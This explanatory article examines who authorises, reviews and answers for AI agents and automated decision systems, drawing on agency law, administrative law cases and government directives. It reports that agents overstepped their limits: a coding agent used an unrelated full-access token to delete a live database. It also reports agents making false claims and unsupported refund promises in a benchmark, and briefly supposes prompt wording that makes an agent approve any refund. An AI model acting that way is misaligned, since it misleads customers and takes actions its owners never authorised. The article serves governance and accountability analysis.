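# Who authorises, reviews and answers for autonomous systems: human review and institutional ownership of delegated authority

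## What does it mean to give a machine authority?

Delegated authority is the right to act on someone else's behalf within limits they set. Companies, public agencies and armed forces have always delegated authority to people, such as a shop manager who approves a discount, a caseworker who grants a benefit or an officer who orders a strike. They now also delegate it to software and machines. Some of these systems make one fixed kind of decision, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a payment. Others are AI agents, programs in which a language model picks its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software.

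Suppose an online retailer lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the returns policy and sends the money back. The retailer's instructions let it refund up to $500 by itself and require it to pass anything larger to the finance team. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, and its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) lists refunds among the jobs that businesses might already be giving to agents.

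### Capability, permission and authority

The agent's capability is what it is technically able to do, such as reading a complaint, working out an amount or writing a persuasive reply. Its permission is what the payment system lets it do with its credentials, such as a login or access token. Its authority is what the retailer has given it the right to do.

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, which Bucci and Lu wrote for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a group that develops digital identity standards, separates authority from capability most directly. It defines authority as "the legitimate right to act", which is separate from how well a system performs. An agent that refunds $700 to a customer who is owed the full amount has done the task accurately, but it has still exceeded its authority if it wasn't permitted to refund that much. The document is labelled "Pre-Draft",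 so its distinction is not yet an established standard.

An agent's permissions can exceed its authority. If the retailer's access token covers refunds of any size, the $500 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and the payment system will accept a $5,000 refund. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, show how such gaps arise. Someone decides that an agent should send one summary to Alice. An engineer turns that decision into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but none enforces the original restriction. Wei and Xiong also cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to AI agents over the internet. About 41% of them exposed tools without authentication, so anyone who could reach those tools had permission to use them, whether or not they had been given the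 authority.

Authority can also exceed permission. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 AI models in a simulated company. In one task, an employee asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue a credit, so the agent should not confirm one. In another, the customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and Finance has not approved it. Across six refund and order tasks, each run three times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in its 18 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 committed a violation in 12 of its 18. Not all six tasks test authority (one tests whether the agent confuses two similar accounts), so the figures measure conduct in refund work generally.

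The kind of violation matters more here than the ranking. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, only 13 contained an action that a stated policy forbade, including attempts that the researchers' software blocked. False claims appeared in 290 runs and unsupported promises in 93. The mix depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose, but it suggests that controlling payment credentials is not enough. An agent with no access to the payment system can still tell a customer in writing that the money is on its way, and its capability then exceeds both its permission and its authority.

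Such a message may have legal effect. Under agency law, the law on acting for others, an organisation can bind itself without expressly granting authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this happens when the organisation's words or conduct represent the agent as having authority and a third party reasonably relies on that representation, which lawyers call ostensible authority. A retailer that puts an agent on its refunds page without mentioning the $500 limit gives customers some reason to rely on what the agent writes. But the classic definition of agency concerns a power that one person holds for another, so it is uncertain whether agency law extends to software.

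Finally, the retailer may delegate tasks that the agent can't do well. For example, it may give the agent both the right and the credentials to judge from photographs whether goods arrived broken, but the agent may be bad at judging this.

Computer security specialists use some of these words differently. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do to things it can reach directly, and "authority" for every effect it can cause, including effects through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read it without having permission. Authority in this sense is a fact about what can happen, not a right. Alan Karp, the editor of Bucci and Lu's draft, defends the security usage in a mailing-list thread, Nicol's *Permity* (2026), so even people who work on the same document do not share one vocabulary. "Principal" is more confusing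 because it has opposite meanings. In *AuthorityLens* (2026) it means the party that receives an authorisation, and in agency law the party that gives one. The legal senses are the useful ones for working out who must answer for a refund.

### Who stands behind the agent

In agency law, the principal is the party on whose behalf another party, the agent, acts. The agent can also be called the delegate, which is less confusing when the actor is an AI agent. The other roles belong to the organisation that runs the system.

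| Role | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The party on whose behalf the system acts | The retailer |
| Delegate | The party that acts for the principal | The AI agent |
| Issuer | The person or body that makes the authority grant and can withdraw it | The head of customer service |
| Reviewer | A person who checks a grant, a proposed action or a past action and can change the outcome | A finance clerk who decides refunds above $500 |
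| Institutional owner | The organisation that must answer for what the system does | The retailer |
| Accountable person | The named individual inside that organisation who answers for the system | The operations director |

The retailer is also the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the provider that built it. One organisation often fills several roles like this, but the roles can be split. If a shopper uses a personal agent run by a technology company, the shopper is the principal and the company is the institutional owner, and their interests can diverge. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but buys at $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller.

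An authority grant is the issuer's recorded permission for the system to take stated kinds of action, with limits, an expiry date and a way to revoke it. The issuer must already hold the authority being granted. Bucci and Lu argue that no automated system generates its own authority, which must come from a person's role, a contract, a statute or a similar source. The organisation chart may not show who holds that authority. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives an invented example of an agent that screens discount requests. The agent's permissions match the roles in the company's documents, but the person the company actually relies on for these decisions has no formal role in the system.

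No grant of authority covers every situation. Riedl and Desai show how the law handles this when the delegate is human. In their example, you ask someone to send a document for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The postal service would cost $75 and a courier $95. Given recent trouble with the post, the courier is a reasonable choice, and the delegate has implied authority to make it. A delegate who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe you the extra $50.

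Software cannot owe anyone $50, so the threat of having to pay does not restrain it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that employers can trust staff with broad access because supervision, professional duty, reputation and the fear of dismissal hold them back. An employer can rebuild some of these restraints in software, for example by turning a rule that two people must sign into an independent approval step. But the agent has no career to lose, and the employer cannot count on it to notice an odd case and stop. Shajari therefore considers capability and access permission together an insufficient basis for delegation. For the same reason, the retailer has to write down things it never had to tell a clerk, such as whether a refund includes the return postage.

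Reviewers supply part of the missing judgment. In a transcript from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer asks a support agent with a $500 limit to refund an $899 charge, and the agent opens a ticket for a billing administrator, as intended. One transcript cannot show how reliably agents escalate such requests, and the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues gives reason to doubt their reliability.

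### Advising and executing

A cautious retailer might let the agent recommend refunds but not issue them. The agent proposes $320, and a clerk clicks to pay. On Bucci and Lu's account, the agent exercises no authority, because a system does so only when it commits resources or changes the state of something, and here the clerk does that. In practice, this means the retailer should put its strongest controls at the point where money leaves the account.

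The distinction between a machine that advises and one that decides weakens when the person reviewing its outputs approves all of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the process is automated and to oversee the system as if it acted alone. It presents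 this as advice on effective oversight, not as an interpretation of the law.

If the agent is right in 98 cases out of 100, a careful clerk will approve about 98 of them, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the clerk has stopped thinking. The EDPS's test depends on why the clerk approved, which the approvals alone do not show. The two cases in which the agent was wrong are more informative, because a careful clerk might object to them, while a clerk who is rubber-stamping (approving without forming a judgment) lets both through. One cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to the EDPS, staff may also rubber-stamp because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct.

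### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a clerk must click before any refund goes out. With a human on the loop, the agent pays by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it pays and nobody is ready to intervene. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a bank's system that blocks suspicious transactions, where an analyst is on the loop and can reverse a block. Its example of a system with the human out of the loop is automatic climate control in a building. It adds a fourth label, human in command, for people who set the rules in advance, such as a company that decides which customer emails an AI may answer. For the retailer's agent, finance staff are in the loop above $500, and below that a supervisor is on the loop at best.

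The labels describe when a person can step in, but not how much the person can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, address this with the oracle machine, a model from the theory of computation in which a program can pause and send a question to an outside source. Here the source is a human. A question counts as real only if the answer can change which results are still possible, and the power to halt the program does not count. If the program sends no real questions, the person is doing "trivial monitoring". If it sends exactly one and returns the answer as its result, they call the arrangement "endpoint action", and if it sends more than one, "involved interaction".

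A clerk who can only approve or reject refunds is in the loop but still doing trivial monitoring, because the agent composes every refund. A clerk who chooses between a refund, a replacement and a voucher performs an endpoint action. It becomes an involved interaction if the agent first asks the clerk whether a scratch counts as a fault, and later asks how much to deduct for wear. Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring may be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to halt the process. They base this on their model and earlier research, and did not test it on reviewers. The model still explains how a company can truthfully report a human in the loop when its decisions involve very little human judgment. Meaningful human control, the standard that people must control a system in substance, responds to the same worry.

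### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, and nobody updates the agent's instructions. For three weeks the agent refuses refunds to customers who are entitled to them. The CMA's guidance describes almost the same fault, in which an agent does not always take the extended returns policy into account.

Legal liability means being exposed to penalties or compensation claims under the law, and here it falls on the retailer. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

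Accountability means having to explain what happened and face the consequences. Inside the retailer this falls on the operations director, who must account to the board for the missed update even if they had never heard of it. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done. One manager may have known that the instructions were out of date and done nothing, or four people may each have reasonably assumed that another had made the change. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. Even then, the retailer would be liable and the director would have to explain what happened.

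Confusing the three tends to hurt the person nearest the machine. If a clerk had approved each of those refusals, the clerk would appear to be at fault, even after seeing only the agent's summary for a few seconds. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame while the faulty system stays in service. They also describe a trade-off in which more frequent human involvement makes a decision easier to explain but makes it harder to tell whether the person or the machine was responsible for it. Adding a clerk can therefore improve refund decisions without settling who should answer for the bad ones.

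A benefits office or an army that delegates to a machine faces the same three questions as the retailer. Who may grant the system its authority? Who reviews what it does, and how much power do they have to change the outcome? Which institution, and which person within it, answers for the result?

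## Who may authorise a machine to decide?

A retailer can let an AI agent handle refunds because the money belongs to the retailer, but officials in a tax office hold only the powers that legislation gives them. A public body therefore has to establish that it may let a machine decide before it asks how well the machine would do so.

### Limits on passing a power on

Legislation usually gives a power to the holder of a particular office, such as a minister or a commissioner. Lawyers start from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that a delegate may not delegate further. Under this maxim, if Parliament gave a power to the commissioner, a person the commissioner picks to use it has no authority to act, and a court can set that person's decision aside. The maxim is a presumption about what legislators intended, so legislation can override it.

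Applied strictly, the maxim would stop a modern government from working. English judges avoided that result in Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943). During the Second World War an assistant secretary signed an order requisitioning a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, and that a decision made by an official under a minister's authority is the minister's own. On that view the minister has delegated nothing, so the maxim does not apply. The minister still answers to Parliament, including for giving important work to somebody too junior to do it. But in R v Adams (2020) the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to personally exercise a power to detain people without trial, although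 Parliament has since legislated against that result.

Lord Greene's practical reason applies easily to software, since an agency with millions of benefit claims needs help more than a wartime ministry did. His other reason is harder to apply, because a program is not accountable to the minister as an assistant secretary is.

One reply is that a program is only a tool, so the official who sets it up makes every decision, as an official calculating a payment on a calculator does. This is convincing when the official has fixed the rules and the program applies them. But public law forbids officials who hold a discretion from binding themselves to a rigid rule, because they must stay open to the unusual case. Fixing the rules more completely in advance therefore makes the program more clearly a tool, but also makes it more likely that the official has unlawfully given up a discretion. If the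 program is left free to weigh each case, nobody in the department has decided on the answer it produces. The Carltona principle does not clearly resolve this problem, and several legislatures have legislated to address it.

### Statutes that attribute a computer's decision to an official

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, arrange to use computer programs for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. The programs must be under the Secretary's control, and the law treats their decisions as the Secretary's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 gives the immigration minister a similar power over designated parts of migration law. Section 495B then allows the minister to replace some of the computer's decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant.

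In the UK, under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a decision of the Secretary of State may be made by an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority, or by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible. This ties each automated decision to a responsible official below the minister, whereas the Australian provisions require only control at the top. Neither country requires anyone to look at the individual case, so the difference may matter little to most claimants, but a British claimant can usefully ask the department which officer was responsible for the computer.

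Section 2 is some evidence that Carltona does not cover computers, because Parliament would not have needed the section if it did. The evidence is limited, since legislators often write a provision to remove a doubt they think is slight.

These provisions determine whose decision it is, but they do not enlarge the official's powers. If the Secretary could not lawfully raise a debt by a certain method, the Secretary's computer cannot either, as Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme of automated welfare debts, showed. The provisions also do not specify which decisions are suitable for a computer. Australia's Administrative Review Council advised in 2004 that systems which decide by themselves are generally suitable only for decisions that involve no discretion. Section 6A contains no such limit, so whoever signs the arrangement chooses which decisions to automate.

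### Pintarich and the letter nobody decided to send

Many departments automate work under laws that contain no such clause. The leading case on this practice is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to do so to a deputy commissioner, and an officer in Hobart had authority to exercise it in the deputy's name. The officer agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax while the office considered whether to waive the interest. He then entered some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 and that this figure included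 estimated interest. According to Accountants Daily, the officer could not change the template's wording or its interest calculation.

Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again on worse terms. The case therefore depended on whether the letter was a decision.

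The judges held, two to one, that it was not. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter, but held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He thought, wrongly, that he needed a more senior officer's approval to waive more than $75,000. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such situations unlikely to arise often.

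Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. The officer had been handling this request, had the authority to grant it and meant to send the letter. Justice Kerr thought the position would be no different if the officer had dictated the letter, a typist had made a mistake, and the officer had signed it unread. In his view, officials cannot disown a decision on the ground that what they sent differs from what they thought. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October (The Tax Institute, 2018).

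The judgment is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerned a person who misused a template, and both sides accepted that waiving the interest required a decision. The tax office chose not to argue the obvious fallback that the officer had made an invalid decision. The majority also conceded that their test may not suit every issue.

Even so, the majority's reasoning is awkward for full automation, because a program working alone has no mental process of the kind they described. Without a provision like section 6A, it may be unable to decide anything in law. Someone granted a waiver by the program could then lose it years later, and someone refused one might have no "decision" for a court to review. *Deliberation and automation* addresses this second danger and argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" in Australia's judicial review statute. Huggins (2018), in *Automated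 Processes and Administrative Law*, questions whether the traditional doctrines still fit. Justice Kerr's test seems better for machines because it places the risk of a faulty template on the agency that chose it. An agency that fears being stuck with its errors can ask Parliament for a time-limited power to correct them.

### The American argument for machine learning

In American law, Congress may give an agency power if it also supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Courts then presume that the agency's head can delegate work to subordinates but not to outsiders, a distinction a federal appeals court drew in U.S. Telecom Association v FCC (2004).

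Coglianese and Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can rely on machine learning within these rules. Machine learning finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. Somebody must specify mathematically what the system should maximise or minimise, known as its objective function. Courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest", so Coglianese and Lehr think a mathematical objective easily passes. They add that judges distrust delegation to private parties because those parties may serve themselves, whereas an algorithm has no interests of its own. Officials still choose the goal and decide how to use the result, which makes the algorithm more like a measuring instrument than a delegate. To judge whether a procedure is fair, American courts weigh the interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government, and an accurate algorithm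 can do well on that test.

Critics reply that the precision hides the policy choice. When a system flags benefit claims for fraud, somebody has to decide how many honest claimants it may wrongly flag for each cheat it catches, and the statute almost never gives that number. Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies often buy such systems as they would buy office equipment, so a contractor's design choices become public policy without deliberation or public comment. Calo and Citron argue more broadly in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies hold wide powers because they are supposed to bring expertise and judgment, and that an agency relying on software it cannot explain undermines that justification.

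Together, these objections show that setting a system's objective is itself an exercise of the agency's power, so the official who authorises the system must understand and approve that objective. Agencies may still have the power to automate.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument also transfers poorly to AI agents. When an agency builds a fraud predictor, it sets the mathematical objective itself. Much of that precision is lost when the agency instead writes prose instructions for an agent built on a commercial language model, which another company trained for general purposes. The assurance about self-interest is also weaker, because the company behind an agent may have its own interests, as in Riedl and Desai's example of the agent that bought from a favoured seller.

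### Canada's graded approvals

An institution with the legal power to automate must still choose who inside it will approve the system. Canada matches that person's seniority to the impact of the decision under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019 and applies to systems that make or assist administrative decisions in federal departments. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees spending and administration.

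Each department scores its own system using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Staff answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The risk score, as a percentage of its maximum, then sets the impact level. Up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

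That deduction can move a system to a lower level, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. A system with 88 risk points scores 52% and falls in level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its risk score drops to 74.8, or 44%, and it falls in level II.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Under the 2023 text, a system at level I or II needed no approval before it began operating. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that preceded the amendments, required approval from the assistant deputy minister, the senior civil servant responsible for the programme. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability among the 2025 improvements. For levels III and IV, the 2023 text and the draft name the same approvers and require a person to make the final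 decision. The table is based on the draft.

| Level | Likely impact | Who approves operation | Peer review | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | Assistant deputy minister | None | The system may decide; people check quality and can override it |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Assistant deputy minister | At least one outside expert | As at level I |
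| III | High and difficult to reverse | Deputy head, the civil servant who runs the department | At least one outside expert | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | Treasury Board | At least two outside experts | A person makes the final decision |

Departments must publish the peer review or a plain-language summary of it. The draft also added a requirement for the assistant deputy minister to approve a summary of how the system is fair and effective, and to send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before the system goes live.

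The directive applies even when a person makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only score an applicant or summarise a file for the officer who decides. It excludes software that calculates a published fee or applies a clear legal age limit. The directive does not apply to some institutions, including the armed forces and the Canada Revenue Agency, so it would not help a Canadian taxpayer in Pintarich's position.

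### American waivers

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 uses a single threshold instead of Canada's four levels. An AI system is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. The assessment must include the results of an independent review and a record that an official accepted the risk. Agencies must also arrange suitable human oversight, but OMB did not adopt Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in the most serious cases.

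The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing, based on an assessment of that system, that the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB and publishes a summary. Limited pilot projects can also proceed without the full set of practices if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them.

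In Canada, the assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer approve a request for an exception, which then goes to a review board for the whole government. An American agency can grant itself an exception and tell OMB afterwards. The chief AI officer is also an odd choice of gatekeeper, because the White House described the role in 2025 as a change agent and advocate for AI. Canada has a milder overlap between promoting AI and overseeing it, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends that a department's chief data officer lead both AI adoption and AI governance.

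### Should the issuer be independent?

The first argument for an independent issuer is that officials may otherwise assess their own systems. In Canada, the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme is responsible for the impact assessment. The assessment sets the system's impact level, and under the 2024 draft that level determines whether the same assistant deputy minister can approve the system. Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This denies the project credit on safeguard questions but makes the system look safer on risk questions.

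This can go wrong without anyone cheating, because a team that has promised savings and spent two years on a project will tend to read an ambiguous question in its own favour. Peer review is a partial check. The draft extended it to the assessment itself, but the department can hire a contractor as the expert.

Independence has drawbacks, however. An undated draft, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, would have required the central review board to approve every system from level II upwards. The 2023 directive has no such step. A single board that examined every triage tool in the federal government could easily develop a backlog, and applicants would wait longer as a result. A central board also knows less about disability claims than the people who process them. It can confirm that a department ran tests, but it may not notice that the test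 cases look nothing like real claimants. Its incentives can also be skewed, because it would share the blame for a scandal but get no credit for a benefit that arrived a month sooner.

Banks have faced a similar problem with the models they use to measure risk. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made. It treated incentives, competence and influence as separate requirements. An outsider may have the right incentives but lack the knowledge or standing to stop a project.

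The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. The programme's staff should make the case for the system, since they understand the work. An independent reviewer should check the impact score and have the power to raise it, because every later safeguard depends on that number and checking it takes far less time than reviewing the whole system. A senior official who runs the service and will have to answer for it should still sign the authorisation. For a level I system, whose mistakes are brief and easy to reverse, even the independent check may take more effort than it is worth. These recommendations are based on incentives, not measured results. More review is justified where errors are fatal, and the US military requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before it develops or fields them.

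### How authority runs through a company

A company doesn't need a statute to let software issue refunds, but its managers also have limited powers. Company law generally gives the board of directors the power to run the business. The board passes much of it to a chief executive, who passes parts of it to managers, often through a written schedule of who may spend or sign what. The UK's model articles for private companies contain a modern form of the old maxim. Directors may delegate their powers to a person or committee, but that person may delegate further only if the directors have specified it. In Australia, the Corporations Act 2001 lets directors delegate to any person and holds each director responsible for how the delegate uses the power, unless the director had good grounds to think the delegate reliable and competent.

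Both sets of rules assume that the delegate is a person, which software is not. The safest reading is that a manager who sets up an agent keeps the delegated power and uses the agent to exercise it. The manager is then the issuer and cannot grant the agent more authority than the manager holds. If the head of customer service may approve refunds of up to $500, they have no authority to let the agent pay $5,000.

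Because an agent works faster than a person, it can exceed a manager's authority without breaking any stated limit. A manager who approves 50 refunds a day, with a limit of $500 each, commits at most $25,000. An agent that approves 10,000 a day under the same limit can commit $5 million. The board set the $500 limit with a human pace in mind and never agreed to that exposure, so whoever authorises the agent should have authority over the total.

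A similar problem arises when an agent receives powers from more than one person. Many companies have one manager approve new suppliers and another release payments, so that no single employee can invent a supplier and pay it. If both managers delegate their powers to the same agent, it can do both, which the company deliberately allowed nobody to do. Only someone senior to both managers, with authority to relax that separation, could validly give the agent both powers.

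Technical records will not reveal these faults. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current agent protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Staff adopt some agents without telling anyone, so nobody has granted those agents authority. The paper argues that directors who never knew about such agents are still exposed, because their duties include taking reasonable steps to find out what is happening in the company.

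## What should a grant of authority contain, and when should it end?

Without a written grant, nobody can compare what an agent did with what it had authority to do. Utah has published an unusually full example. In January 2026 the health company Doctronic began a trial in which its AI system renews prescriptions for patients in the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The table compares its terms with invented ones for the retailer's refund agent, which may now pay no more than $200 at a time.

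| Part of the grant | Refund agent (illustration) | Utah's prescription trial |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refunds owed under the returns policy | Renew existing prescriptions |
| Permitted actions | Refund the original payment card and tell the customer | Authorise renewals of listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days; no new prescriptions, changes of treatment or controlled substances |
| Limits | $200 per refund, 30 refunds an hour, $5,000 in total | A limited number of renewals per drug before the patient must see a clinician; no ceiling on the total |
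| Conditions | The order exists and the returns period is still open | The system has verified the patient's identity and prescription and asked about side effects, allergies and other drugs |
| Named owner | The operations director | Doctronic, whose chief executive signed |
| Escalation rule | Larger or disputed refunds go to a finance clerk | Complex cases go to a physician, as does any case where the patient or pharmacist asks |
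| Duration | Three months | 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more |
| Revocation | The head of customer service can withdraw access at any time | The state office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason |

Stating the purpose of a grant settles cases that a list of permitted actions misses. Suppose the agent has a grant for settling refunds and pays a customer $150 to delete a bad review. The agent is allowed to make payments and the sum is under the $200 limit, but the payment falls outside the grant's purpose. Software can enforce the limit exactly, but a person usually has to judge whether a payment fits the purpose, so the issuer should put as much as possible into limits and conditions that software can check.

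Utah's agreement also shows why the grant must name the owner separately. A patient can't tell from the name on the prescription who answers for it. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic while the company keeps to the terms, and made a similar promise to any doctor involved only as the named prescriber on the system's renewals. Patients keep whatever right they have to sue the company.

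An escalation rule needs to cover what happens when nobody responds. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) proposes that every payment on hold should have a responsible employee, a substitute and a deadline. When the deadline passes, the case moves up to someone else, but the delay never gives the software authority to release the money.

### How much can go wrong before someone stops it

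The limits determine how much a faulty agent can cost. As an illustration, suppose a fraudster discovers wording that makes the refund agent approve any request. The agent can pay $200 at a time and 30 times an hour, and the retailer takes four hours to notice the problem and revoke its access. The most the retailer can lose is

$200 × 30 × 4 = $24,000.

Halving the response time halves that figure. A total limit of $5,000 stops the agent after 25 maximum-size refunds, which take 50 minutes. The loss then stays at $5,000 whether the retailer notices after four hours or four days.

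This works only if the payment system enforces the total and the allowance doesn't refill by itself. A limit of $5,000 a day would let the fraudster take $20,000 over four days. The total also interrupts work on ordinary days. If genuine refunds average $40, the agent pays out $1,200 an hour and uses up its $5,000 in a little over four hours. Someone must then renew the allowance, and can check a sample of refunds before doing so. A higher total means fewer interruptions but a larger possible loss.

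The four hours are the sum of several delays. Kurz and colleagues separate the time it takes to detect a problem, notify someone, assess the problem and stop the system. In their model, a person who monitors the software counts as a control only if all four steps are finished before the payment goes through.

Some actions do their full damage at once. PocketOS, which runs a software platform for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on an interview with the founder, Jeremy Crane, and his public post. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do that, it searched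 for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed every operation at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, including deletion, and the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. The agent deleted the live database and its backup, and the incident took nine seconds.

No revocation procedure works in nine seconds, and a spending limit would not have helped. Crane had configured explicit safety rules for the agent, but the token's permissions went far beyond them, like the retailer's access token that covers refunds of any size. If the token had worked only in the test environment, or had excluded deletion, Railway's system would have refused the command. A backup that the token could not reach would have limited the damage from the deletion. This account is Crane's own, and a founder explaining an outage to customers has some reason to stress his suppliers'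 failings. But the token's broad permissions are enough to explain how the deletion was possible.

### Passing authority on

An agent may hand part of a job to another agent. Under the rule of attenuation, each onward delegation may keep the authority the same or narrow it, but never widen it. If the refund agent asks a second agent to deal with damaged parcels, it can pass on its own $200 limit or a lower one, such as $50, but not $300. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp, undated editor's draft) adds that systems must enforce this rule at every delegation, because a limit set at the start doesn't automatically apply to later ones.

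Bucci and colleagues advise against banning onward delegation. An agent that cannot create a narrower credential for its helper is likely to share its own, which gives the helper all of the agent's access. A ban makes more sense between organisations, where a transfer changes who is accountable. Doctronic, for example, may not transfer its rights under the Utah agreement without the state's written consent.

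Narrowing each grant does not limit the total that can be spent under all of them. If the refund agent authorises five helpers to pay out $5,000 each, no helper has more authority than the agent did, but together they can pay out $25,000. The helpers need to draw on one shared allowance. Kurz and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two payments of 40 units under a cap of 70. Each payment fits when the software checks it against the full cap, but together they come to 80. In their model, the software checks the cap and books the payment in a single step, so it checks the second payment against the remaining 30 units and holds it.

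### A credential that names a person and a scope

A shop, bank or website that receives a request from an agent needs some way to see the grant behind it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a method that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widespread standards for logging in and for giving one online service limited access to another. It works as follows:

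1. The person logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies them.
2. The person registers the agent with the provider, and a second token describes the agent.
3. The person signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It can state what the agent may do, when the authority expires and where to check whether the person has revoked it.
4. The service that receives the agent's request verifies the tokens before it grants access.

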